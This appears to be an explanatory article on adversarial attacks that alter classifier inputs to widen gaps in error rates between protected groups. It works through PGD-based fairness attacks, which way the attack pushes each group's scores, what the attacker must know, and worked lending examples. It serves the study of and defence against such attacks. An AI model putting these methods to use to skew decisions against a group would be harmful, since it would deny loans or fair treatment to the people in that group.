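# Attacks on the fairness of classifiers: changing inputs to break equalized odds and equal opportunity

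## Error rates, fairness criteria and altered inputs

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. It might predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, or decide whether a post is hateful. Research on algorithmic fairness compares a classifier's errors across protected groups, people who share a characteristic such as sex, race or age. Research on adversarial machine learning examines how deliberate changes to inputs, data or models make classifiers fail. Fairness attacks belong to both fields. The attacker tries to make errors fall more heavily on one group than on another, and may care little about the total number of errors.

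A classifier can pass a fairness test on ordinary data and fail it once someone alters the inputs. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) showed this on CelebA, a large set of face photographs. A small perturbation widened the gap between the shares of actual positive cases that the classifier recognised among younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. A later version of the work, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), states that existing methods for training fair models do not guarantee fair predictions when the inputs change imperceptibly.

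### Scores, errors and who bears them

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. For example, a lender might approve everyone whose credit score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful refusals. Altering an input changes the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold.

Every decision then has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it labels negative. A true negative is a negative case that it labels negative, and a false positive is a negative case that it labels positive. Counting these outcomes separately for each group gives the rates used in the rest of this section. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive, and the false-negative rate (FNR)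 is one minus the TPR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that the classifier labels positive.

Who an error harms depends on how the classifier is used. In lending, with repayment as the positive class, a false negative is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turns away, and the applicant bears most of the harm. A false positive is a loan that ends in default. The lender loses money, but *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of how predictions change the world they describe, points out that the default also impoverishes the borrower. The default may hurt the borrower more than a refusal would have. According to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a denied credit inquiry may lower a person's credit score, but only slightly compared with a default. Raising a group's false-positive rate in lending can therefore harm that group, even though its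 members get more loans.

In recidivism prediction, the positive class is usually reoffending. According to a University of Toronto course page (2026), a false positive then means jailing someone who would not have reoffended, and a false negative means releasing someone who does. The first error harms the defendant, and the second harms the public. Some papers reverse the labels. *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) treats low criminal tendency as the positive class, so a wrongly jailed defendant is a false negative. It helps to check which coding a paper uses before interpreting a gap in one error rate.

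In content moderation, the groups being compared can be the people who write the posts or the people the posts are about. When hate speech is the positive class, a false positive harms the author of a harmless post by removing it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes how classifiers systematically misjudge some communities' reclaimed slurs and in-group language. A false negative leaves hate online, where it harms the users who see it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that fully automated moderation would either remove large amounts of non-hateful content or miss a substantial share of the hate.

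*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared error rates by the group a statement was about. One language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison controlled for wording and varied the identity, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Gaps in false negatives mostly remained under the same control. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from the sentences in a benchmark, even without an attacker.

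### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the classifier's decision and G for the protected group, with 1 as the positive label. Demographic parity requires groups to receive positive decisions at the same rate, whatever their true labels:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity was already common when Hardt, Price and Srebro criticised it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and proposed two alternatives. They objected that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive.

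Their main proposal, equalized odds, compares people who have the same true label:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 the formula equates the groups' true-positive rates, and for y = 0 their false-positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the first half:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro had in mind cases where the positive label is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. Equal opportunity then requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but it doesn't restrict how the lender treats those who would default. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity, the weaker criterion, where false negatives are the greater fairness concern. Swapping the positive and negative labels doesn't change equalized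 odds, which constrains both error rates, but it makes equal opportunity constrain the error rate it previously left unconstrained.

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but so does a useless one that accepts everybody, so papers report accuracy as well. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of true label, group and decision, and not on the features behind the decision. An auditor can therefore check them without access to the model, but a passing result applies only to the inputs in the audit, not to altered ones.

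Real classifiers rarely meet either criterion exactly, so researchers report a fairness gap, the difference between groups in the relevant rate. Equalized odds involves two such gaps, and papers combine them in different ways. If the TPR gap is 10 points and the FPR gap is 4, one paper may report the sum (14), another the maximum (10) and another the average (7). This alone often makes headline figures from different papers not comparable.

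### A table of counts

The following invented lender has 200 applicants from each of two groups. Half of group A and a quarter of group B are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| – accepted (true positives) | 80 | 40 |
| – rejected (false negatives) | 20 | 10 |
| Unqualified applicants | 100 | 150 |
| – accepted (false positives) | 20 | 30 |
| – rejected (true negatives) | 80 | 120 |
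| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 35% |

Equalized odds holds, and so does equal opportunity, but demographic parity fails by 15 points. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, give an identity that accounts for such a gap. A group's acceptance rate equals its base rate times its TPR, plus 1 minus the base rate times its FPR. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference in acceptance rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR minus FPR, here 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. They also prove that demographic parity does not limit the equal-opportunity gap. If both groups have a base rate of one half, a lender that accepts exactly the qualified people in one group and exactly the unqualified people in the other satisfies demographic parity with a TPR gap of 100 points.

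Some papers, including Chai and Wang's, use "disparate impact" to mean a violation of demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues describe an older legal usage, the "80% rule", which compares acceptance rates as a ratio. Group B's acceptance rate is 70% of group A's, so this lender would fail the rule while meeting equalized odds perfectly.

The lender also fails a criterion that requires accepted applicants to be equally likely to be qualified in each group. Of the people it accepts, 80% are qualified in group A (80 of 100) and only 57% in group B (40 of 70). People disagree about whether this difference is unfair. An attacker who targets equalized odds takes equalized odds as the fairness criterion and tries to make the classifier violate it.

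Reversing the decision on one qualified applicant changes group B's TPR by two percentage points and group A's by one, because group B has half as many qualified applicants.

### Altered inputs and projected gradient descent

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, most often to each pixel or field separately.

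The standard way of finding a harmful change within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update in essentially this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y) ) )

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's score moves away from the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each pixel or field to raise the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of that direction, moves every coordinate by a small step α, applies the projection Π to bring any coordinate more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and repeats. As written, this is an accuracy attack, since it raises the loss on each case without regard to group. A fairness attack replaces L with a measure of the gap between groups and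 keeps the rest of the procedure the same.

PGD is a strong attack, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change to an input. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. A failed PGD attack is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that a classifier resists gradient-based attacks.

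The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs PGD on the training cases at each round and adjusts the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Perturbations can also serve a benign purpose. Wang and colleagues used them to try to make a deployed classifier's decisions fairer without retraining it. They trained a generator to alter face images within a fixed budget so that the classifier could no longer pick up gender from them.

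A budget can only be interpreted if its units are given. For images, a common choice is 8/255, about 3% of the range of each pixel. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that an ordinarily trained image classifier misclassified 100% of test images under a PGD attack of that size. Tables of personal data have no equivalent of a change too small to see. Rivas and Frank let their attack change six numeric fields in Adult, a benchmark of census records used to predict income. These fields included age, years of education and weekly working hours. They measured ε in standard deviations and left all categorical fields fixed. They present the result as a controlled study of the mechanism and do not claim that the altered records describe people who could exist.

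The stated budget can also be larger than any change the attack can make. In Rivas and Frank's adversarial training, ε was 0.3, but the attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move a field by at most 0.10. They disclose this, and they used larger steps for the final tests.

### Where the attacker intervenes and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts these attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts. An evasion attack alters inputs at test time, after training. The model itself doesn't change, so the damage lasts only as long as altered inputs keep arriving. A poisoning attack adds or changes records or labels in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves on unaltered inputs.

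A backdoor attack needs access both during training and when the model is used. The attacker plants a trigger during training, such as a small pattern in some of the images, and later adds the same pattern to an input to set off the misbehaviour. Without the trigger the model can look normal, so an audit on clean data may find equal error rates and miss the backdoor. An attacker with access to the model's parameters or training code can plant the backdoor without access to the training data.

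Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate gradients from how the scores change. If they contain only the final decision, the attacker has to search for the decision boundary by trial and error, although recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the altered inputs on the real target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system, for example the architecture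 but not the parameters.

To widen the gap between groups at test time, an attacker usually also has to know or guess which group each case belongs to and, for equalized odds, its true label. Benchmarks include both, but an outsider attacking a working system may have neither.

### Output classes are not protected groups

Anyone who searches for "fair adversarial training" will mostly find work on a different problem. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier adversarially on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. Its accuracy on automobiles was 93% on clean images and 67% under attack. On cats it was 65% and 17%. They named this the "robust fairness" problem and proposed that error rates should be about the same for every true label:

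Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y | Y = y) ≈ Pr(Ŷ ≠ Y), for every class y

The formula does not include the protected group. The requirement happens to hold in the table of counts, since the lender misjudges 20% of all qualified applicants and 20% of all unqualified ones. Suppose the lender instead accepts 85 of group A's qualified applicants and 35 of group B's, and nothing else changes. It still accepts 120 of the 150 qualified applicants, so accuracy on each class stays at 80%. But the true-positive rates are now 0.85 for group A and 0.70 for group B, so equal opportunity fails by 15 percentage points. A classifier can also satisfy equalized odds without meeting the requirement. If its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.40 in both groups, its accuracy is 90% on one class and 60% on the other.

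The literature on class-wise fairness is large and still growing. *Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) has "fair adversarial training" in its subtitle and addresses differences in robustness between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) uses inequality measures from welfare economics and reports that "cat" is the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models examined. The wording often invites confusion between classes and groups of people. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu) measures fairness as the variance of accuracy under attack across classes, yet cites the need to avoid discrimination against "classes (groups or populations)" as motivation. Xu and colleagues warn that a robustly trained face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. That may be true, but their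 main experiments compare classes of animals and vehicles rather than groups of people.

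## Mathematical analysis: how an attack on equalized odds is built

Chai and Wang's 2023 preprint turns ordinary PGD into a fairness attack by making it maximise a gap between groups. The abstract of the 2025 version, by Chai and colleagues, still states that attacks on different fairness criteria are equivalent, which is only partly true. The objectives, update rule and proof below come from the preprint, and the lender's figures are invented.

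### From counted decisions to average scores

Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a person with features x, a number between 0 and 1, and let the lender accept anyone who scores at least 0.5. The true-positive rate of a group with n qualified applicants is then

TPR = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) ≥ 0.5 ]

where the sum runs over those n applicants and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lowering one applicant's score from 0.80 to 0.60 leaves this rate exactly where it was. The rate changes only when a score crosses 0.5, and there it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. PGD needs a slope to follow, and a counted rate has none.

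Chai and Wang avoid this problem by averaging the scores themselves. The average score of a group's qualified applicants replaces its TPR, and the average score of its unqualified applicants replaces its FPR. These averages respond to every small change in an input, so they have gradients. A smooth replacement for a counted quantity is called a relaxation.

The relaxed gap can differ greatly from the real one. Suppose the qualified applicants in group A all score 0.55 and those in group B all score 0.45. Their average scores differ by 0.10, but the TPRs differ by 1 because the lender accepts all of A's qualified applicants and none of B's. If A's qualified applicants score 0.95 and B's score 0.55, the averages differ by 0.40, but the TPRs are equal because the lender accepts them all. An attack that maximises the relaxed gap can therefore use much of its budget on people whose decisions never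 change, so an evaluation should count the decisions after the attack.

Rivas and Frank found the same mismatch when building a defense. They trained income classifiers under a limit on the gap in average scores between men and women. The tightest limit they tried allowed a gap of about 7.1 percentage points. On attacked test records, the gap in actual decisions averaged 0.25 points for logistic regression and 2.91 points for a small neural network. Both averages were below the limit, but they note that the limit does not formally guarantee this.

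### The objectives

Write m(A) for the average score of everyone in group A, m(A,1) for the average among its qualified members and m(A,0) for the average among its unqualified members, and likewise for B. The preprint's objective for demographic parity is

L = | m(A) − m(B) |

and its objective for equalized odds is

L = | m(A,1) − m(B,1) | + | m(A,0) − m(B,0) |

The attacker changes each person's features to make L as large as possible, without moving any feature by more than ε. The second objective adds the relaxed TPR gap to the relaxed FPR gap, so its largest possible value is 2.

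Dropping the term for unqualified people leaves an objective for equal opportunity:

L = | m(A,1) − m(B,1) |

Unqualified applicants no longer appear in the formula, so the attacker has no reason to touch their records.

### One person's gradient

Take one qualified applicant, i, from group A, and suppose that A's qualified applicants currently have the higher average score. The absolute value then equals m(A,1) − m(B,1), and applicant i's score enters it with a weight of one over the number of qualified people in A. Call that number n(A,1). The gradient of L with respect to this applicant's features is

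∇ᵢL = + ∇f(xᵢ) / n(A,1)

For a qualified applicant j in group B it is

∇ⱼL = − ∇f(xⱼ) / n(B,1)

If B's qualified applicants were ahead, the plus and minus signs would swap. The same reasoning applies to unqualified applicants, using the sign of the gap among them. The comparison between groups therefore determines whether the attack pushes each person's score up or down.

PGD keeps only the gradient's signs, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign. The group size therefore drops out, and the update becomes

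xᵢ ← Π( xᵢ + α · dᵢ · sign( ∇f(xᵢ) ) )

where dᵢ is +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", and α and Π are the step size and projection of ordinary PGD. With 100 qualified applicants in A and 50 in B, an equally sensitive score gives the applicant in B a raw gradient twice as large, yet both applicants' features move by the same step. Group size still matters for the result, since one reversed decision shifts the smaller group's rate by more. An attacker who could alter only a few dozen applications would do better to begin with qualified people in B.

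The directions for each criterion, when group A has the higher average score overall and among qualified applicants, are as follows.

| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds, A also ahead among the unqualified | Equalized odds, A behind among the unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | up | up | up | up |
| A, unqualified | up | no change | up | down |
| B, qualified | down | down | down | down |
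| B, unqualified | down | no change | down | up |

When one group has the higher rate of positive decisions on both labels, the equalized-odds attack pushes each person in the same direction as the parity attack does. When A has the higher rate among people whose true label is positive and B has the higher rate among those whose true label is negative, the attack pushes A's members towards correct decisions and B's members towards wrong ones.

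Once the attacker has chosen the signs, the best change to each person's application doesn't depend on the changes to anyone else's. Each person has a separate budget, and L is a sum of separate contributions, so the attacker maximizes L for those signs by raising or lowering each score as far as possible. The attacker can therefore alter applications one by one as they arrive.

A careful attacker would try both signs of the gap for parity, or all four combinations of signs for equalized odds, and keep the best result. An absolute value has no derivative at zero, where the gap of a perfectly fair classifier would be, and software commonly returns a gradient of zero there, so an attack on the absolute gap would stall before its first step. Even when the gap isn't zero, widening it in its current direction may not produce the largest gap, because the group that is slightly behind might have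 more people just below the threshold.

*Adversarial Latent Feature Augmentation for Fairness* (Jung, Chai and Wang, 2025) fixes the sign in advance. Its attack maximises the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. If group membership and the positive label go together in the clean data, the attack raises that group's signed distances and lowers the other group's. If the covariance is negative, it does the reverse. The covariance was positive in the Adult census data (0.0439) and negative in COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending (−0.0198), so the attack ran in opposite directions on the two datasets. Like the parity attack, it ignores individual true labels. Jung and colleagues apply it to the inputs of a neural network's last layer and use the altered cases to retrain that layer.

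### What the attacker must know and control

The formulas imply a fairly long list of requirements.

- The attacker needs to know which way each feature moves the score. White-box access supplies this directly, and confidence scores allow an estimate. For a linear classifier the signs of the weights are enough.
- The attacker needs each person's protected group. A wrong guess sends that person in the wrong direction and works against the attack.
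- For equalized odds and equal opportunity, the attacker also needs each person's true label. The parity attack doesn't use it.
- The attacker needs the direction of the present gap, which means one sign for parity or equal opportunity and two for equalized odds. A sample of similar people can supply these signs, though for the last two criteria it has to be labelled.
- The attacker must be able to change features before the classifier reads them, preferably in both groups. Changing one group's inputs can still widen the gap, but by less.

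In lending, the true label is the hardest of these to get, because nobody knows at the time of application who will repay. An attacker could use a prediction instead, such as the classifier's own decision, but that decision is wrong for every applicant the classifier misjudges.

If one group leads among both the qualified and the unqualified, the directions in the third and fourth columns depend only on group, not on individual labels. The attack pushes everyone in the leading group up and everyone in the other group down. An attacker who has learned from an old labelled sample that one group leads in both cases can therefore attack equalized odds knowing only which group each person belongs to.

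### A linear classifier

Let the score before the logistic function be

z = x₁ − 2x₂

The logistic function f = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into a number between 0 and 1. It gives f = 0.5 at z = 0, so the lender accepts an applicant when z is at least 0. The gradient of f is f(1 − f) times the weights (1, −2). When PGD takes the sign, f(1 − f) and the group size drop out because both are positive, which leaves (+1, −1).

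Suppose an applicant from the group whose scores the attacker wants to lower has z = 0.2, and the budget is 0.1 per feature. The attacker lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1. The first change lowers z by 0.1 and the second lowers it by 0.2, so z falls to −0.1. The score f falls from about 0.55 to about 0.475, and the lender rejects the application.

No change within the budget could have moved z further, because z in a linear classifier can move by at most the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. An applicant at z = 0.4 would fall to 0.1 and still get the loan. In the other group, the same budget lifts a rejected applicant from −0.2 to 0.1, which is enough for approval.

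Features that the attacker can't change drop out of the sum. If x₂ were fixed, z could move by only 0.1, and the applicant at 0.2 would still be accepted. Adding features that the attacker can change lets z move further. With a thousand such features, each with a weight of 0.1 in absolute value, a budget of 0.01 can move z by 1.0. This is partly why changes too small to see can be effective in images, which have many thousands of pixel values.

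The effect on the error rates depends on how many people are close to the threshold. Return to the lender with equal TPRs, which accepts 80 of 100 qualified applicants in group A and 40 of 50 in group B. Suppose that 10 of A's 20 rejected qualified applicants are within 0.3 below the threshold, and 15 of B's 40 accepted ones are within 0.3 above it. Pushing A up and B down gives

TPR of A = 90/100 = 0.90

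TPR of B = 25/50 = 0.50

The TPR gap rises from 0 to 40 percentage points, although only 25 of the 150 qualified applicants receive a different decision. If the attacker controls only group B's applications, the gap is 30 points.

Suppose the attacker instead pushes A down and B up. If 10 of A's accepted qualified applicants and 2 of B's rejected ones are close enough to the threshold to cross it, the TPRs become 0.70 and 0.84. This gap of 14 points is almost two-thirds smaller than the gap from pushing A up and B down. An audit of the original decisions would have shown equal TPRs but not how many people were near the threshold.

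In the linear case, the gradient's sign never changes as the input moves, so PGD reaches the exact optimum if it takes enough steps to use the whole budget. In a neural network, the sign can change from one point to the next, so PGD is no longer guaranteed to reach the optimum.

### Does an attack on demographic parity also break equalized odds?

The parity attack needs no true labels, so it would be a convenient way to attack equalized odds if success against one criterion ensured success against the other. The preprint argues that it does. Its proof begins with the triangle inequality, which says that the sum of two absolute values is at least the absolute value of the sum. Applied to the equalized-odds objective, this gives

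L ≥ | [ m(A,1) + m(A,0) ] − [ m(B,1) + m(B,0) ] |

The right-hand side resembles a parity gap, and the preprint describes it as a weighted one. Within each group, it gives qualified and unqualified people equal total weight, whereas an ordinary average would weight them by their numbers. In group B, with 50 qualified and 150 unqualified applicants, each qualified applicant therefore has three times the weight of an unqualified one.

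The claim is correct for an attack that succeeds completely, where the weights make no difference. Everyone in one group scores 1 and everyone in the other scores 0, so the first group's TPR and FPR are both 1, the second group's are both 0, and the equalized-odds objective reaches its maximum of 2.

The claim fails as a general inequality between the two gaps, because a classifier can have a parity gap without an equalized-odds gap. Suppose the base rates are one half in group A and one quarter in group B. A perfect classifier accepts those same fractions, so its parity gap is 25 percentage points and its equalized-odds gap is zero.

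An identity from Rivas and Frank shows how much of a parity gap must come from unequal error rates. With π for a group's base rate,

parity gap = π(A) · [TPR(A) − TPR(B)] + (1 − π(A)) · [FPR(A) − FPR(B)] + [π(A) − π(B)] · [TPR(B) − FPR(B)]

Here the parity gap is A's acceptance rate minus B's. The first two terms are a weighted average of the TPR and FPR differences. The last term comes from the difference in base rates, and since TPR minus FPR lies between −1 and 1, it can never be larger in size than that difference. It follows that

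larger of the TPR and FPR gaps ≥ size of the parity gap − size of the difference in base rates

For this lender, the base rates differ by 25 points. Once a parity attack pushes the parity gap past 25 points, equalized odds must fail. At a parity gap of 60 points, either the TPRs or the FPRs differ by at least 35 points. When base rates are equal, the equalized-odds gap is at least as large as the parity gap.

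Below that limit, a parity attack can even repair equalized odds. Suppose a different lender sees the same applicants and accepts 70 of the 100 qualified people in group A, 45 of the 50 in group B, and 20% of the unqualified people in each group. Group A's acceptance rate is 45% and group B's is 37.5%, so the parity attack pushes A up and B down, assuming the average scores are in the same order. But B has the higher TPR, 0.90 against 0.70. If the budget is enough to reverse the decisions on 10 qualified people in A and 5 in B, and on no one else, both TPRs become 0.80 and both false positive rates stay at 20%.

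| | Before the parity attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A accepted | 45% | 50% |
| Share of B accepted | 37.5% | 35% |
| Parity gap | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| TPR of A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| TPR of B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| TPR gap | 20 points | 0 |
| FPR gap | 0 | 0 |

The attack has doubled the parity gap and removed the equalized-odds gap. A larger budget would reopen the TPR gap, with A ahead. Rivas and Frank prove that the leading group changes only when the two TPRs shift relative to each other by more than the original gap, which is 20 points here. The attack would have to shift them by more than 40 points to leave a TPR gap wider than the original.

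Rivas and Frank, testing a defence rather than an attack, also found on real records that narrowing the parity gap can reverse the TPR gap. Their neural network, trained adversarially and tested under an accuracy attack, had a parity gap of 18.89 points and a TPR gap of 9.87 points, both in men's favour. Adding a limit on the parity gap cut that gap to 9.59 points but moved the TPR gap to 9.79 points in women's favour. These are averages over three runs, and the TPR gaps have standard deviations of about 5 points, so their similar size means little. The limit also reversed the TPR gap in logistic regression, from 16.06 points in men's favour to 2.74 in women's.

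Jung and colleagues avoid unequal base rates by balancing the data before they attack. They sample repeatedly from the smaller cells until qualified and unqualified members of both groups are equally numerous. Both base rates are then one half, the last term of the identity vanishes, and the parity gap is half the sum of the signed TPR and FPR differences, so the equalized-odds sum is at least twice the parity gap. Someone attacking a working lender can't choose who applies, but can weight each applicant when deciding which group to push up. For the lender with TPRs of 0.70 and 0.90, the weighted acceptance rates are 45% for A and 55% for B, so the weighted attack would push B up and widen the TPR gap from the first reversed decision.

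The sign rule that Jung and colleagues use would lead to the opposite choice, because A has the higher base rate. They base the rule on an assumption stated in their motivation, that if a biased classifier accepts one group more often, that group will have the higher false-positive rate and the other group the higher false-negative rate. This pattern is common, but a difference in acceptance rates doesn't guarantee it. The lender just described accepts A more often, yet wrongly rejects 30% of A's qualified applicants, against 10% of the other group's.

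Their proof that the attack raises the equalized-odds gap is also weak because it treats as constants some terms that the attack can change. The proof shows that the attack's objective is at most a multiple of the gap plus these terms. The terms depend on how many members of each group have scores in each part of the range, and the attack moves people's scores from one part to another. Raising the objective could therefore raise these terms and leave the gap unchanged.

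### The converse

A successful attack on equalized odds does not always maximise the parity gap, as the preprint acknowledges in a remark after its proof. Suppose group A has the higher average score among qualified applicants and the lower one among unqualified applicants, so that the classifier separates A's members better than B's. The equalized-odds attack widens both differences. If it succeeds completely, the lender accepts all of A's qualified applicants and none of its unqualified ones, and does the reverse in B. The TPR and FPR gaps are then both 100 points, but with some base rates there is no parity gap.

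The acceptance rates tell a regulator very little about this. Group A's acceptance rate is now its base rate, and group B's is one minus its base rate, which gives

size of the parity gap = | π(A) + π(B) − 1 |

With base rates of 50% in A and 25% in B, the lender accepts 50% of A and 75% of B. This 25-point parity gap favours B, the group for which every decision is wrong. If both base rates are 50%, the parity gap is zero, so a monitor that tracks only acceptance rates would show no disparity even though equalized odds is violated as badly as possible.

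The preprint therefore proves something weaker than equivalence. A complete parity attack always produces a complete equalized-odds attack, but the reverse holds only if the same group ends up ahead among both the qualified and the unqualified. The outcome of an incomplete attack, the usual case under a small budget, depends on the base rates and on which group was ahead for each label at the start.

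## Mathematical analysis: how attacking fairness differs from attacking accuracy

An accuracy attack lowers the scores of qualified applicants and raises those of unqualified ones. A parity attack depends only on group, raising scores in the advantaged group and lowering them in the other. Chai and Wang compare the two attacks across eight cells, one for each combination of group and outcome. The attacks move scores in the same direction in four cells and in opposite directions in the other four.

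### The eight cells

The table applies their comparison to the lender from the table of counts, assuming that group A has the higher average score. The last column shows the result of a push strong enough to move the score across the threshold, if the threshold lies in the direction of the push.

| Group and original outcome | Applicants | Accuracy attack | Parity attack | Result of the parity attack |
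|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true positive | 80 | down | up | still correctly approved |
| A, false negative | 20 | down | up | wrongful rejection corrected |
| A, false positive | 20 | up | up | still wrongly approved |
| A, true negative | 80 | up | up | new wrongful approval |
| B, true positive | 40 | down | down | new wrongful rejection |
| B, false negative | 10 | down | down | still wrongly rejected |
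| B, false positive | 30 | up | down | wrongful approval corrected |
| B, true negative | 120 | up | down | still correctly rejected |

The two attacks push the classifier's score in the same direction for A's unqualified applicants and B's qualified ones, 150 people in all, and in opposite directions for the other 250. For those 150, PGD produces the same altered application under either attack. For a qualified applicant in B, for example, the loss is −log f. The gradients of this loss and of the parity objective are both negative multiples of ∇f, so their signs match, and with the same budget and step size the two attacks take identical steps.

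The direction of each push depends on the person's group and true label. The lender's original decision affects only whether the push creates an error, corrects one, or leaves the decision unchanged. An accuracy attack always pushes away from the true label, so it can create errors but never correct them. A parity attack does both, and the corrections help the attacker. Approving the 20 qualified people whom the lender wrongly rejected in A raises A's TPR, and rejecting the 30 unqualified people it wrongly approved in B lowers B's FPR.

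The pattern can differ for equalized odds and equal opportunity. If group A has a higher acceptance rate than group B among qualified applicants but a lower one among unqualified applicants, an equalized-odds attack pushes predictions in the same direction as the accuracy attack for everyone in B and in the opposite direction for everyone in A. An equal-opportunity attack does the same, but only for qualified applicants.

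### Complete attacks

If an accuracy attack succeeds on every application, the lender rejects all qualified applicants and approves all unqualified ones, so both groups have a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 1. Accuracy is zero, but the equalized-odds gap is also zero, as it would be for a perfect classifier.

A classifier with equal error rates across groups doesn't necessarily satisfy demographic parity. The lender now approves half of group A and three-quarters of group B, which are the shares of unqualified applicants in each group. In Rivas and Frank's identity for the parity gap, the terms for unequal error rates are zero, leaving only the base-rate term, 0.25 × (0 − 1) = −0.25.

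A complete parity attack approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B. Both error-rate gaps reach 100 points, but the lender is still right about A's qualified applicants and B's unqualified ones. With N for the number of applicants in a group and π for its base rate,

accuracy = [ N(A) · π(A) + N(B) · (1 − π(B)) ] / [ N(A) + N(B) ]

For this lender that is (100 + 150)/400, or 62.5%. The formula doesn't depend on how good the classifier was before the attack. If the groups are the same size and the base rates are 90% in A and 10% in B, accuracy after the attack is 90%, so a lender that began at 80% would become more accurate while approving people purely by group.

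Small budgets rarely allow a complete attack, and a partial accuracy attack can leave an equalized-odds gap even when a complete one would not. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, an accuracy attack on the linear classifier from the previous section can cause the rejection of 10 of A's approved qualified applicants and 15 of B's, because they are close to the threshold. The TPRs fall to 0.70 and 0.50, which opens a gap of 20 points even though the attack ignores group. The attack adds 25 errors among qualified applicants. The fairness attack with the same budget opened a gap of 40 points but added only five errors on net, because it caused 15 new errors and corrected 10 old ones.

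In Rivas and Frank's experiment on the Adult census records, a partial accuracy attack widened the parity gap between men and women. At a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, the attack lowered the balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate) of an ordinarily trained logistic regression by 12.34 points and widened its parity gap by 4.91 points. For a small neural network trained the same way, the changes were 15.52 and 5.58 points. The TPR gap changed by less than 2 points, up in one model and down in the other, which is well within the variation between runs.

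Their identity suggests that the growth came from the false-positive rates. Men in Adult have the higher base rate, and an accuracy attack shrinks the base-rate term by lowering women's TPR and raising their FPR. The TPR gap barely changed, so the attack must have raised men's FPR by more than women's. Checking only equal opportunity would have shown almost no change, because it compares only TPRs.

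### Overall accuracy during an attack

The lender from the earlier example approves 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. An attacker first gets 10 of group B's 40 correctly approved applicants rejected, then gets 10 of group A's 20 wrongly rejected applicants approved.

| | Before | After 10 rejections in B | After 10 approvals in A as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
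| TPR of B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TPR gap | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy in A | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy in B | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Applicants approved | 170 | 160 | 170 |

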